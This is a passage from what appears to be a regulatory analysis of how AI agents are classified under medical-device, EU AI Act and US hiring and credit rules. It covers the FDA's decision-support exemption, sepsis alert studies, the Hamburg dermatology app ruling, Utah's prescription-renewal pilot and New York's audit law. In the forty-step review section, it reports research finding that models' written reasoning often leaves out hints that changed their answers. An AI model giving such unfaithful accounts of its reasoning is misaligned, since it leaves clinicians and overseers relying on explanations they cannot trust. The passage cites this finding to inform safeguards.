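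The tools connected to an agent are stronger evidence of what the provider intends, if the provider chose them. A built-in connection to an applicant database, with a button labelled "screen candidates", is hard to reconcile with terms of use that exclude hiring. If a customer's programmer wrote the connection, it doesn't show what the provider intended. Marketplace tools fall between these two cases. A provider that reviews another company's hiring tool, lists it under "Human resources" and recommends it to customers is arguably promoting the use of its agent for hiring.

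The deployer's standing prompt is often the best written evidence of what an agent is for. A prompt such as "You are a recruitment assistant. Score each CV from 1 to 10" states the purpose explicitly. But because the deployer wrote it, it shows the deployer's purpose and not the original provider's, and its legal effect depends on whether the deployer has become a provider. If the provider supplied the same words as a template, they are part of the provider's own presentation of the product. Anyone classifying an agent should therefore record each prompt and tool, along with who wrote or chose it.

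*Mind The Gap*, discussing British guidance, argues that the prompt and the tools an agent can reach set the bounds of its purpose. Article 3(12) uses a different test, but the argument suggests how a provider could make an exclusion credible. An office agent that can't connect to applicant databases, and is instructed in its standing prompt to decline to rank candidates, gives its provider much better evidence of the exclusion than a clause deep in a contract. The prompt may fail, as Weissman and colleagues found with medical instructions. Withholding database access is more reliable, although a user can still paste in the CVs.

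In health care, a purpose test stops being useful when one agent has too many purposes. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, argue that medical device rules in the EU and the US assume static products with narrow tasks. A hospital agent might summarise a record, suggest a diagnosis, order a test and plan treatment in one session. If its maker listed only the summary as its purpose, the list would be false. If the maker listed every purpose, it would need evidence for each of them and for combinations that nobody has tried.

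Freyer and colleagues suggest that regulators could first use enforcement discretion, accepting that an agent is a device but not enforcing some of the requirements. Over a longer period, they would develop more flexible approval routes. Eventually, regulators might treat agents somewhat like doctors in training, who earn more independence as they demonstrate competence under supervision. A licence and supervised experience establish what a doctor may do, rather than a stated intended purpose.

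The idea fits general agents better than a list of uses does, but it depends on assessments that predict how an agent will behave with real patients. Passing an examination predicts less about an agent than about a doctor, because a provider can replace the agent's model overnight. Enforcement discretion is easier to introduce, but if regulators waive requirements before anyone has tested an agent across its actual range of tasks, patients are relying on the provider's own account of what the agent is for.

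## Checking the claim that a clinician makes the decision

If an agent's purpose is medical, its provider can still argue that the agent only advises and that a clinician makes the decision. In the United States, this argument can take software out of medical device law. In the EU, it has nearly the opposite effect, because software that informs a clinician's decision falls into a class that a notified body has to assess.

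### The four criteria of the American exemption

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption applies to each function of a program separately, and a function must meet all four criteria to qualify. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | What the function must do | A function that fails |
|---|---|---|
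| 1 | avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from test instruments and sensors | detects an irregular heartbeat in an ECG trace |
| 2 | display or analyse medical information, such as a diagnosis, a lab result or a guideline | analyses raw sensor data instead |
| 3 | support or give recommendations to a health care professional | tells a patient how much insulin to take |
| 4 | let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to be relied on primarily | ranks treatments but withholds the studies behind the ranking |

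A program does not meet the fourth criterion just because the clinician has the authority to decide, as two of the FDA's examples show. In both, the doctor chooses the treatment. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because it shows the doctor the full studies, the strength of each, the ones that best match the patient and the reason for the ranking. The other program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the closest matches.

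The FDA also recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which data it needs, and which data are missing for the patient. It asks them to put the most relevant information first, because a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation if it is buried in detail. Makers can't leave out the basis on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

The criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a maker can meet it even if doctors approve every recommendation without reading it. The FDA tries to limit this by considering automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. Congress also let the health secretary bring a software function back under device law by formal order if the function is reasonably likely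 to have serious adverse health consequences.

An agent can lose the exemption in the middle of a task by failing the first criterion. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA also treats five consecutive heartbeat intervals in a patient's record as a pattern when software uses them to look for a rhythm problem. An agent with access to the whole record may open such data without anyone having planned it. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore needs to use the scaffolding to block the agent's access to images and sensor data.

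### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA drafted its guidance in 2017 and revised the draft in 2019. Under the 2019 draft, which used a risk framework from an international group of device regulators, the agency would not have regulated some lower-risk software even if a clinician could not review the basis for its recommendations. The final guidance of September 2022 dropped that framework in response to comments, according to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*. Enzyme's *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023) calls the final guidance a drastic departure from the draft, for example in what counted as "medical information about a patient".

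The biggest changes concerned the third criterion. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* explains that software could no longer meet that criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction or supported a time-critical decision. The FDA also treated a risk score for a particular condition as a specific output. A program that listed four possible antibiotics could be exempt, but one that named the best was a device.

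The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. It argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and would harm patients by discouraging new products (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The group wanted software to be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency alone to make software a device. Its legal argument was that Congress had exempted recommendations to doctors as long as the doctors could see how the software reached them (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Industry Group Petitions FDA to Withdraw CDS*). Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition, on free-speech grounds (BioWorld, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

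Not all companies objected. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found the clarity helpful. A company that expects to go through FDA review has a commercial reason to want its competitors reviewed too, though it may also simply want to know the rules.

The coalition was right about single recommendations. The statute refers to "supporting or providing recommendations", and that wording doesn't require more than one. Busy doctors will also often pick the first item on a ranked list, so deleting the other items changes less than the 2022 reading implied. The FDA had a stronger argument about urgency, because a doctor with thirty seconds can't review very much.

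The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and corrected it later that month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version included the chairman of the Senate's health committee. Under the revision, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, where the statute supports it better.

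| Function, for use by a clinician | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ranked treatment options with their sources | exempt | exempt |
| long-term risk of heart disease from routine test results | device | FDA does not enforce |
| risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | device | device |
| the one suitable antibiotic | device | FDA does not enforce |
| alarm for sepsis or stroke | device | device |

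Software in the "does not enforce" rows is still legally a device. The FDA could reverse this policy in another guidance document, and it made this change without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The same article notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA commissioner presented it as promoting AI. (The current version does mention AI techniques once, in a list of methods that makers might describe to users.) Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) observes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so makers must infer its meaning from examples. In one example, a program may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

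Several kinds of drug are reasonable first treatments for high blood pressure. If an agent drafts a prescription for only one of them, ready for the doctor to sign, it recommends a single option where several are appropriate, so the FDA's new policy probably doesn't cover it. The agent's provider would do better to show the doctor all the options, even though a completed prescription saves more time.

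### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics matter a great deal, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, which makes sepsis an attractive problem for prediction software.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that calculated a patient's sepsis risk from data already in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without an FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

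| Result at an alert threshold of 6 | Number |
|---|---|
| Stays that would have triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model detected | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases that it missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Detected cases in which clinicians had not given timely antibiotics | 183 |

An alert could have helped most in the 183 cases in the last row. The model would have flagged about 38 stays for each of those cases. It would have scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

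Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Such results depend on the threshold and the hospital, so the study doesn't give an error rate for every hospital that used the model or for the current version.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports another problem. Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Part of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from clinicians' earlier actions, such as ordering tests because they suspected an infection. A doctor who takes such a score as independent confirmation may therefore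 be relying on their own earlier suspicion.

A clinician made every treatment decision at the hospitals that used the model, but this gave limited protection. Having a professional in charge works best when the model gives wrong advice, since a nurse can examine a patient after a false alarm and find nothing wrong. When the model misses a case, the nurse has nothing to review, and in Wong and colleagues' study two-thirds of the sepsis cases produced no alert. Staff also learn to pay less attention to alerts when false alarms are frequent.

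In April 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool from Prenosis. It combines up to 22 measurements, including blood tests for inflammation, and places each patient in one of four groups according to their risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, reported that it ranked patients correctly 81% of the time at hospitals whose data was not used to develop it.

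That figure isn't directly comparable with Epic's 63%. Prenosis designed its tool for patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, while Epic's model covered nearly everyone in the hospital. Review required Prenosis to name the patients its tool was for and provide evidence on them before selling it for that use. Michigan's researchers checked Epic's model after hospitals were already using it.

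The argument against regulating these alerts is that delaying their use also harms patients. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied Bayesian Health's sepsis system at five hospitals and found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study was not a randomised trial, and wards that confirm alerts promptly may simply be better staffed. Still, if an alert does save lives, a year's delay for regulatory review means that some patients die who would have lived. The FDA's current guidance nonetheless classifies software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm as a device, both because it gives a specific diagnosis and because it supports an urgent decision.

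### Europe's Rule 11 and the Hamburg skin app

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. Its Rule 11 sorts medical software by what could happen if a decision based on the software's information went wrong.

| Possible result of the decision | Class | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| death or irreversible harm | III | yes |
| serious harm or surgery | IIb | yes |
| anything less serious | IIa | yes |
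| none, because the software informs no diagnosis or treatment | I | generally no |

Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa or IIb. Makers can certify most class I software themselves, so the boundary between class I and class IIa is the important one. If a maker tells a European authority that "our software only provides information for the doctor's decision", that description closely matches the condition for class IIa.

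Dermanostic and OnlineDoctor, two German skin-care services, disputed how much information the software has to provide. A patient photographs a rash, fills in a questionnaire and sends both through an app to a dermatologist, who replies later. OnlineDoctor sued Dermanostic, which had put its app in class I and certified it without a notified body (Taylor Wessing (2025)).

The Regional Court of Hamburg sided with Dermanostic in January 2024, but the city's Higher Regional Court reversed the decision on 20 June 2024. Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024) reports that the appeal court banned the app from the market unless it was certified in class IIa or higher. The court required this certification because the app recorded and passed on information that a doctor used for a diagnosis, even though the app did not interpret the photographs.

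The German digital health association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung objected in *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024) that such software collects no data of its own and only forwards the patient's data in a structured form. The consultancy OpenRegulatory argues that EU guidance treats telemedicine software as a communication system, which isn't a medical device, and that neither the court nor the defendant mentioned this guidance. CMS warns in *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany* that the court's broad reading could leave very little in class I.

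These objections seem right about the photographs. An email program also carries information that doctors use, and *Snitem*, the prescribing software case, left storage and transmission outside the definition of a device. The questionnaire is a harder case, because whoever writes it decides what the dermatologist learns. But Dermanostic had given its app a CE mark as a class I device (A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*), so it was difficult to argue that the app was not a device. The remaining dispute was about the app's class, and the wording of Rule 11 is unfavourable to Dermanostic on that question.

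The lawsuit also had commercial motives. DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit* reports that OnlineDoctor's own app was not yet certified in class IIa either, but it was older and could rely on transitional rules. Dermanostic later changed its app, and Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reported that the new version could stay on sale during the litigation. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Rule 11 yet, so courts in other countries may disagree with the Hamburg court.

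The Hamburg reading would cover agent steps that look like office work. An agent that collects a patient's symptoms before an appointment and writes a half-page summary for the doctor does more than Dermanostic's app, because it also chooses what to leave out.

### How the medical class decides high-risk status

The AI Act makes a medical device high-risk only if a third party has to assess it. AI software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while self-certified class I software is not, at least by this route. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that the Act builds on product law's risk classes without changing them. It adds that the rule applies equally to software supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service, which is how most agents reach customers.

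If a court moves an app from class I to class IIa under Rule 11, its maker needs a notified body and, from August 2028, must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, provided the app is an AI system. Dermanostic's app, as the court described it, might not be an AI system, because forwarding photographs involves no inference. It would be one if the maker added a model that sorts the photographs by urgency.

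In December 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 of the device regulations so that software starts in class I, with higher classes for more serious medical situations. It also proposed moving the device regulations to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as lawmakers have since done with machinery. AI requirements would then apply to medical software only through device law.

The revision does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so medical devices are still in Section A. Anyone classifying a medical agent now should use the existing Rule 11 and expect high-risk status from class IIa upwards. The narrower definition of "safety component" that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 won't help a provider whose agent is itself a medical device, because a device counts as a product, not a component.

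Makers have a decent case for the proposed Rule 11. Assessment by a notified body is slow and expensive, and the current rule requires it even for software whose worst mistake would leave a patient using the wrong skin cream for a few days. But the provider of a class I agent would avoid both the notified body and the high-risk requirements, so it would have an incentive to describe the medical situation as mild. Even if a skin agent is sold for "minor rashes", users will still send it photographs of melanomas.

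### Agents that order tests and draft prescriptions

Applied to agents, the two regimes give quite different results:

| What the agent does | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| lists suitable tests with reasons, and the doctor orders one | can be exempt | device in class IIa or above, high-risk |
| drafts a prescription for the only suitable drug, and the doctor signs | device, but the FDA may not enforce | the same |
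| drafts a prescription for one of several suitable drugs | probably a device | the same |
| orders a test or renews a prescription itself | not exempt | probably the same, perhaps a higher class |

The last row is not exempt in the United States because the exemption covers recommendations, not orders. The laboratory will draw the blood whether or not a doctor has looked at the reasons for the order. A provider might reply that the agent is only doing office work, such as repeating a standing order for a yearly test. That argument is convincing if a doctor has set the test, the patient and the date, but not if the agent chooses any of them on medical grounds.

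A European provider could read Rule 11 literally and argue that the same agent belongs in class I. The rule concerns information "used to take decisions", and an agent that decides by itself gives no information to anyone, so it would count as "all other software". This reading can hardly be right, because it would put the most independent software in the lowest class. The regulation also puts treatment devices that diagnose patients and adjust their own treatment, such as automatic defibrillators, in class III, the highest class.

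The FDA asked for views on agents in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It would rate each function on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the steps on the independence scale as general information, information that pushes the user towards an action, action under a clinician's supervision and fully autonomous action. The FDA would judge by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive.

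The two scales can produce unexpected rankings. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than autonomously starting treatment for a stroke. Telling a patient how to adjust insulin only provides information, but it would rank high because a mistake could be severe and the patient can't check it. Using both scales is a better way to think about agents than simply dividing advice from decisions.

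But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the scales don't tell developers whether a function is a device. The FDA says only that some agents may be devices and others may not be. It also asks whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to apply them only to tools that meet the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)).

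The FDA has cleared at least one agent, UpDoc, which helps people with type 2 diabetes take the right dose of insulin. Under the December 2025 clearance, a clinician sets a treatment plan with instructions for changing the dose. The patient reports readings to the agent by voice or chat and receives the next instruction under that plan (McGuireWoods). The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin-dosing product, the d-Nav System. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

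UpDoc's maker can reasonably say that a clinician makes the decision, because the clinician chose the rules for every later dose. The language model can still record a spoken "fifteen" as "fifty", so the conversation needs testing, but nobody has to reconstruct the model's reasoning to learn why the dose went up by two units. Digital Health Insights reports that the company aims to go further, with an agent that can adjust doses and order lab tests between visits, while the company's chief executive insists that the cleared product is not an "AI doctor". If a later version chose the dosing rules itself, the argument that a clinician makes the decision would no longer work.

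### Reviewing a forty-step run

Suppose a doctor asks an agent what to do about a patient whose blood pressure is still high despite treatment. Over forty steps, the agent searches three years of notes, opens eleven of them, collects lab results, estimates kidney function, retrieves a guideline, rules out two drugs, checks interactions and drafts a prescription for a third. The doctor has two minutes before the next patient. Can the doctor independently review the basis for that draft?

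The provider usually replies that the agent keeps a complete log. At 15 seconds a step, reading the log would take ten minutes, longer than many doctors would need to choose the drug themselves. The log also records only what the agent opened, and the important fact may be in a note it never opened. If the agent skipped note 12, which records that the patient fainted on this drug in 2024, the prescription could be wrong even though every logged step was correct.

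Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each of forty steps is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. A doctor therefore shouldn't treat an error somewhere in the run as rare. Fewer than a third of prescriptions would be wrong, though, because many mistakes are harmless and agents correct some of their own.

A provider may instead offer a short explanation that the model writes at the end. This is much easier to read, but it may not describe what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but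 a fluent explanation by itself is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

The provider can make a stronger reply that the law requires the basis of the *recommendation*, not every step that led to it. Doctors accept a specialist's letter without seeing every step of the specialist's reasoning. If the agent shows the draft with the relevant guideline passage and the five facts the draft depends on, each linked to its place in the record, the doctor can check the recommendation without the log. The agent's account of its own reasoning then doesn't need to be accurate, because the doctor is judging the drug against the facts. The FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first supports this approach.

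This works for the blood pressure case only if the doctor can also tell what the agent left out. The agent could list the notes it did not open and any recorded side effects, whether or not it considered them relevant. This works less well when a recommendation depends on weighing dozens of notes, as in deciding whether a patient's confusion is dementia or a drug effect, because no short list of facts is enough to support the conclusion. It doesn't work at all for steps that have already had an effect. If the agent ordered a scan at step 12 and told the patient to stop a tablet at step 20, reviewing the final draft comes too late to prevent either. The FDA suggests testing, among other abilities, whether agents stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

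A provider could test whether doctors really review an agent's work by giving them finished runs, some with planted errors such as an outdated weight or an overlooked allergy, and counting how many errors they catch in the time they normally have. If doctors caught only half of them, it would be hard to argue that they were relying on their own judgement. The FDA already says that some makers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion.

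### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by testing an agent meant to work without a doctor checking each case. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the safeguards, which include automatic escalation and doctors' review of the output for the first 250 patients. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy.

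The agent questions the patient and decides whether to renew a prescription. It can't write a first prescription (Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine, guideline-based work that slows clinics down. Without the agent, patients who can't get an appointment in time may run out of their tablets, which for some drugs is more dangerous than an imperfect renewal.

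Results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking the agent's work, appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. So in about six or seven of every 100 cases, the agent recommended renewal and the doctor did not agree. The seriousness of those disagreements matters more than the percentage. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

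If doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (three divided by 250, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). That would be reassuring for a small clinic but less so for a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, which could still make up to about 1,200 serious errors.

The information available to the agent may matter as much as its reasoning. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The office compared the agent with ordinary practice, which is fair because doctors also renew prescriptions without complete information. But an agent that relies on the patient's answers won't learn that last month's blood test showed failing kidneys if the patient doesn't know.

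Utah's agreement covers only state law, so it doesn't determine whether the agent is a medical device under federal law. The clinical decision support exemption would be hard to use once the doctors stop checking, since no professional would then receive a recommendation to review. Doctronic's best remaining argument is that a doctor made the real decision when first prescribing the drug. That would be persuasive if the agent only passed on refills the doctor had already authorised. But a prescription expires so that somebody will reconsider whether the patient should take the drug, and in this pilot the agent does this.

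## Checking the claim that a person decides in hiring, credit and public services

Many employers, lenders and benefits offices have staff approve what software proposes, so providers outside medicine also argue that a person makes the decision. How much this argument helps them depends on how the law treats that person's role. Under the EU AI Act, a human reviewer matters only for the Article 6(3) exception for systems that don't materially influence the decision. New York City, California and Colorado consider the person's role when defining which tools they regulate, so an employer there can sometimes avoid the rules by giving a recruiter a larger role.

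### The Article 6(3) filter

To use the filter, a provider has to show that the system's task meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates each of them in its draft guidelines:

| Condition | Could qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) performs a narrow procedural task | sorts school applications by the grade applied for | labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the assessor |
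| (b) improves the result of a completed human activity | flags contradictions in a finished decision | proposes a substantially different decision |
| (c) detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | finds inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | works out criteria from old decisions and proposes a new assessment |
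| (d) performs a preparatory task | gives a caseworker the relevant legal provisions | recommends how to decide the case |

A system has to meet only one condition to qualify for the filter, and the provider doesn't have to prove separately that the system is harmless. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. Under Recital 53, this means the system has no impact on the decision's substance and thereby its outcome.

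These positions are not fully consistent. The recital's example of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. A CV reader does this, yet its mistakes can keep an applicant from getting the job. A company that sells only a CV reader can still rely on the recital, since lawmakers chose the example. Its case is weaker if the reader also decides which experience is relevant, because the Commission says that judging the value of data goes beyond procedure.

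The bar on profiling overrides all four conditions. Software profiles people when it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. An agent that ranks applicants or predicts whether a borrower will repay does this, so its provider can't use the filter. The bar can also apply when the software evaluates someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for recruitment decisions that depart from company policy could meet condition (c), but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if the software draws no conclusions about them.

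### What human involvement changes in the EU

The European Commission treats the type and degree of human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

In a benefits office, one AI system might give the caseworker the legal provisions, rules on jurisdiction and any internal guidelines that apply to a claim. The Commission says this could be preparatory, because the system doesn't evaluate the claim. Another system might read the claim and recommend refusing it. The caseworker may have the same power to decide in both cases, but the Commission regards the second system's specific recommendation as decisive and therefore not preparatory.

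A system influences caseworkers less if they reject half of its recommendations than if they always follow them, so a provider might object that influence should be judged by what caseworkers actually do. But that test could make the same software high-risk in an office in Lyon and exempt in one in Lille, and the provider has to classify it before either office uses it.

Paragraph 90 of the draft also denies the filter to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude even a duplicate detector running inside an agent. The Commission's whole-system rule is narrower because it applies only when the linked parts together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 also cites a paragraph about natural persons, which suggests a drafting mistake. The provider of an agent that only files documents therefore has a good argument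 that the agent still qualifies for the filter.

Under EU data protection law, the test is instead whether a decision rests *solely* on automated processing, so a human decision-maker would seem to matter more. In *SCHUFA Holding*, C-634/21, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the score didn't count as a decision, the only decision would be the bank's, and the bank couldn't explain it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company whose agent scores borrowers for other lenders, if loan officers nearly always follow the score.

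### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was an early attempt to regulate hiring software by how much it contributes to a decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recounts that the city enacted the law in 2021 and that it took effect in 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

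The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a ranked list that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview substantially assists the recruiter. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gave the phrase a narrower meaning in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer

- relies on its output alone,
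- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

This rule is easy to apply to a written scoring formula, but small changes in the formula can change the answer:

| How the employer weights the criteria | Covered? |
|---|---|
| software score 40%, interview 30%, written test 30% | yes |
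| one-third each | no |
| two scores from different software 30% each, interview 40% | apparently not, though software contributes 60% |

The department had reason to be precise, because "substantially assist" might cover a keyword search, and employers need to know whether they must pay for an audit. But few recruiters use fixed weights. Someone who looks at an agent's ranking, skims a few CVs and picks five people can't say what percentage of the decision came from the ranking. The employer can nearly always claim that the ranking mattered less than experience, and nobody outside the company can check.

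### The missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might use no such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the department's rule, or might be ignoring the law. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell which of the three explanations applies. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

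In the audits that did appear, nearly all the impact ratios were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have reconsidered whether the law applied to it. Wright and colleagues thought this discretion might help explain the high ratios.

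A published audit may also reveal less than it seems to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which draws on audits carried out under the law, lists data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups among the areas that need attention.

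In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about these tools did not reach the right place.

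The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department did not look very hard. But the auditors wrote "potential" because they too would have needed to know how recruiters used each tool. The low number of complaints is even weaker evidence of compliance, because an applicant who sees no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

### California's change of threshold

California's privacy agency went through a similar argument before its rules were final. Its drafts used the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and successive versions covered less and less:

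| Version | Tools covered, besides those that decide alone |
|---|---|
| late 2023 | tools that facilitate a human decision |
| 2024 | tools that "substantially facilitate" one, for example by producing a score that is a key factor |
| May 2025, and the final rules | tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making |

The 2024 wording would have covered a lender whose loan officer relied mainly on an automated score, but the final wording does not cover the lender if the officer's involvement is real enough.

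The agency estimated that the May 2025 revisions would cut businesses' first-year costs by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million, according to CalMatters. It also expected that about 90% of the businesses originally covered by these requirements would no longer be covered. Many of those businesses presumably used fairly minor tools. The estimate does not show how many job applicants or borrowers lost the protection of the rules, which one would need to know to judge whether the saving was worth it.

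Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the final test. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must

1. know how to interpret and use the output,
2. review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

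The second part of California's test, which requires analysis, is the most demanding. A recruiter with full authority who approves a list without opening a CV has analysed at most the list. California's test is stricter here than New York's, which depends on the weight given to the output and not on how carefully anyone reads the other material.

From 1 January 2027, businesses must give notice before using covered technology for a significant decision, answer requests for information about it and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The rules apply only to businesses subject to California's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. An employer they don't cover may still have duties under the state's broader employment regulations.

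### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law regulates technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance, housing and public benefits, and it has no category of high-risk systems.

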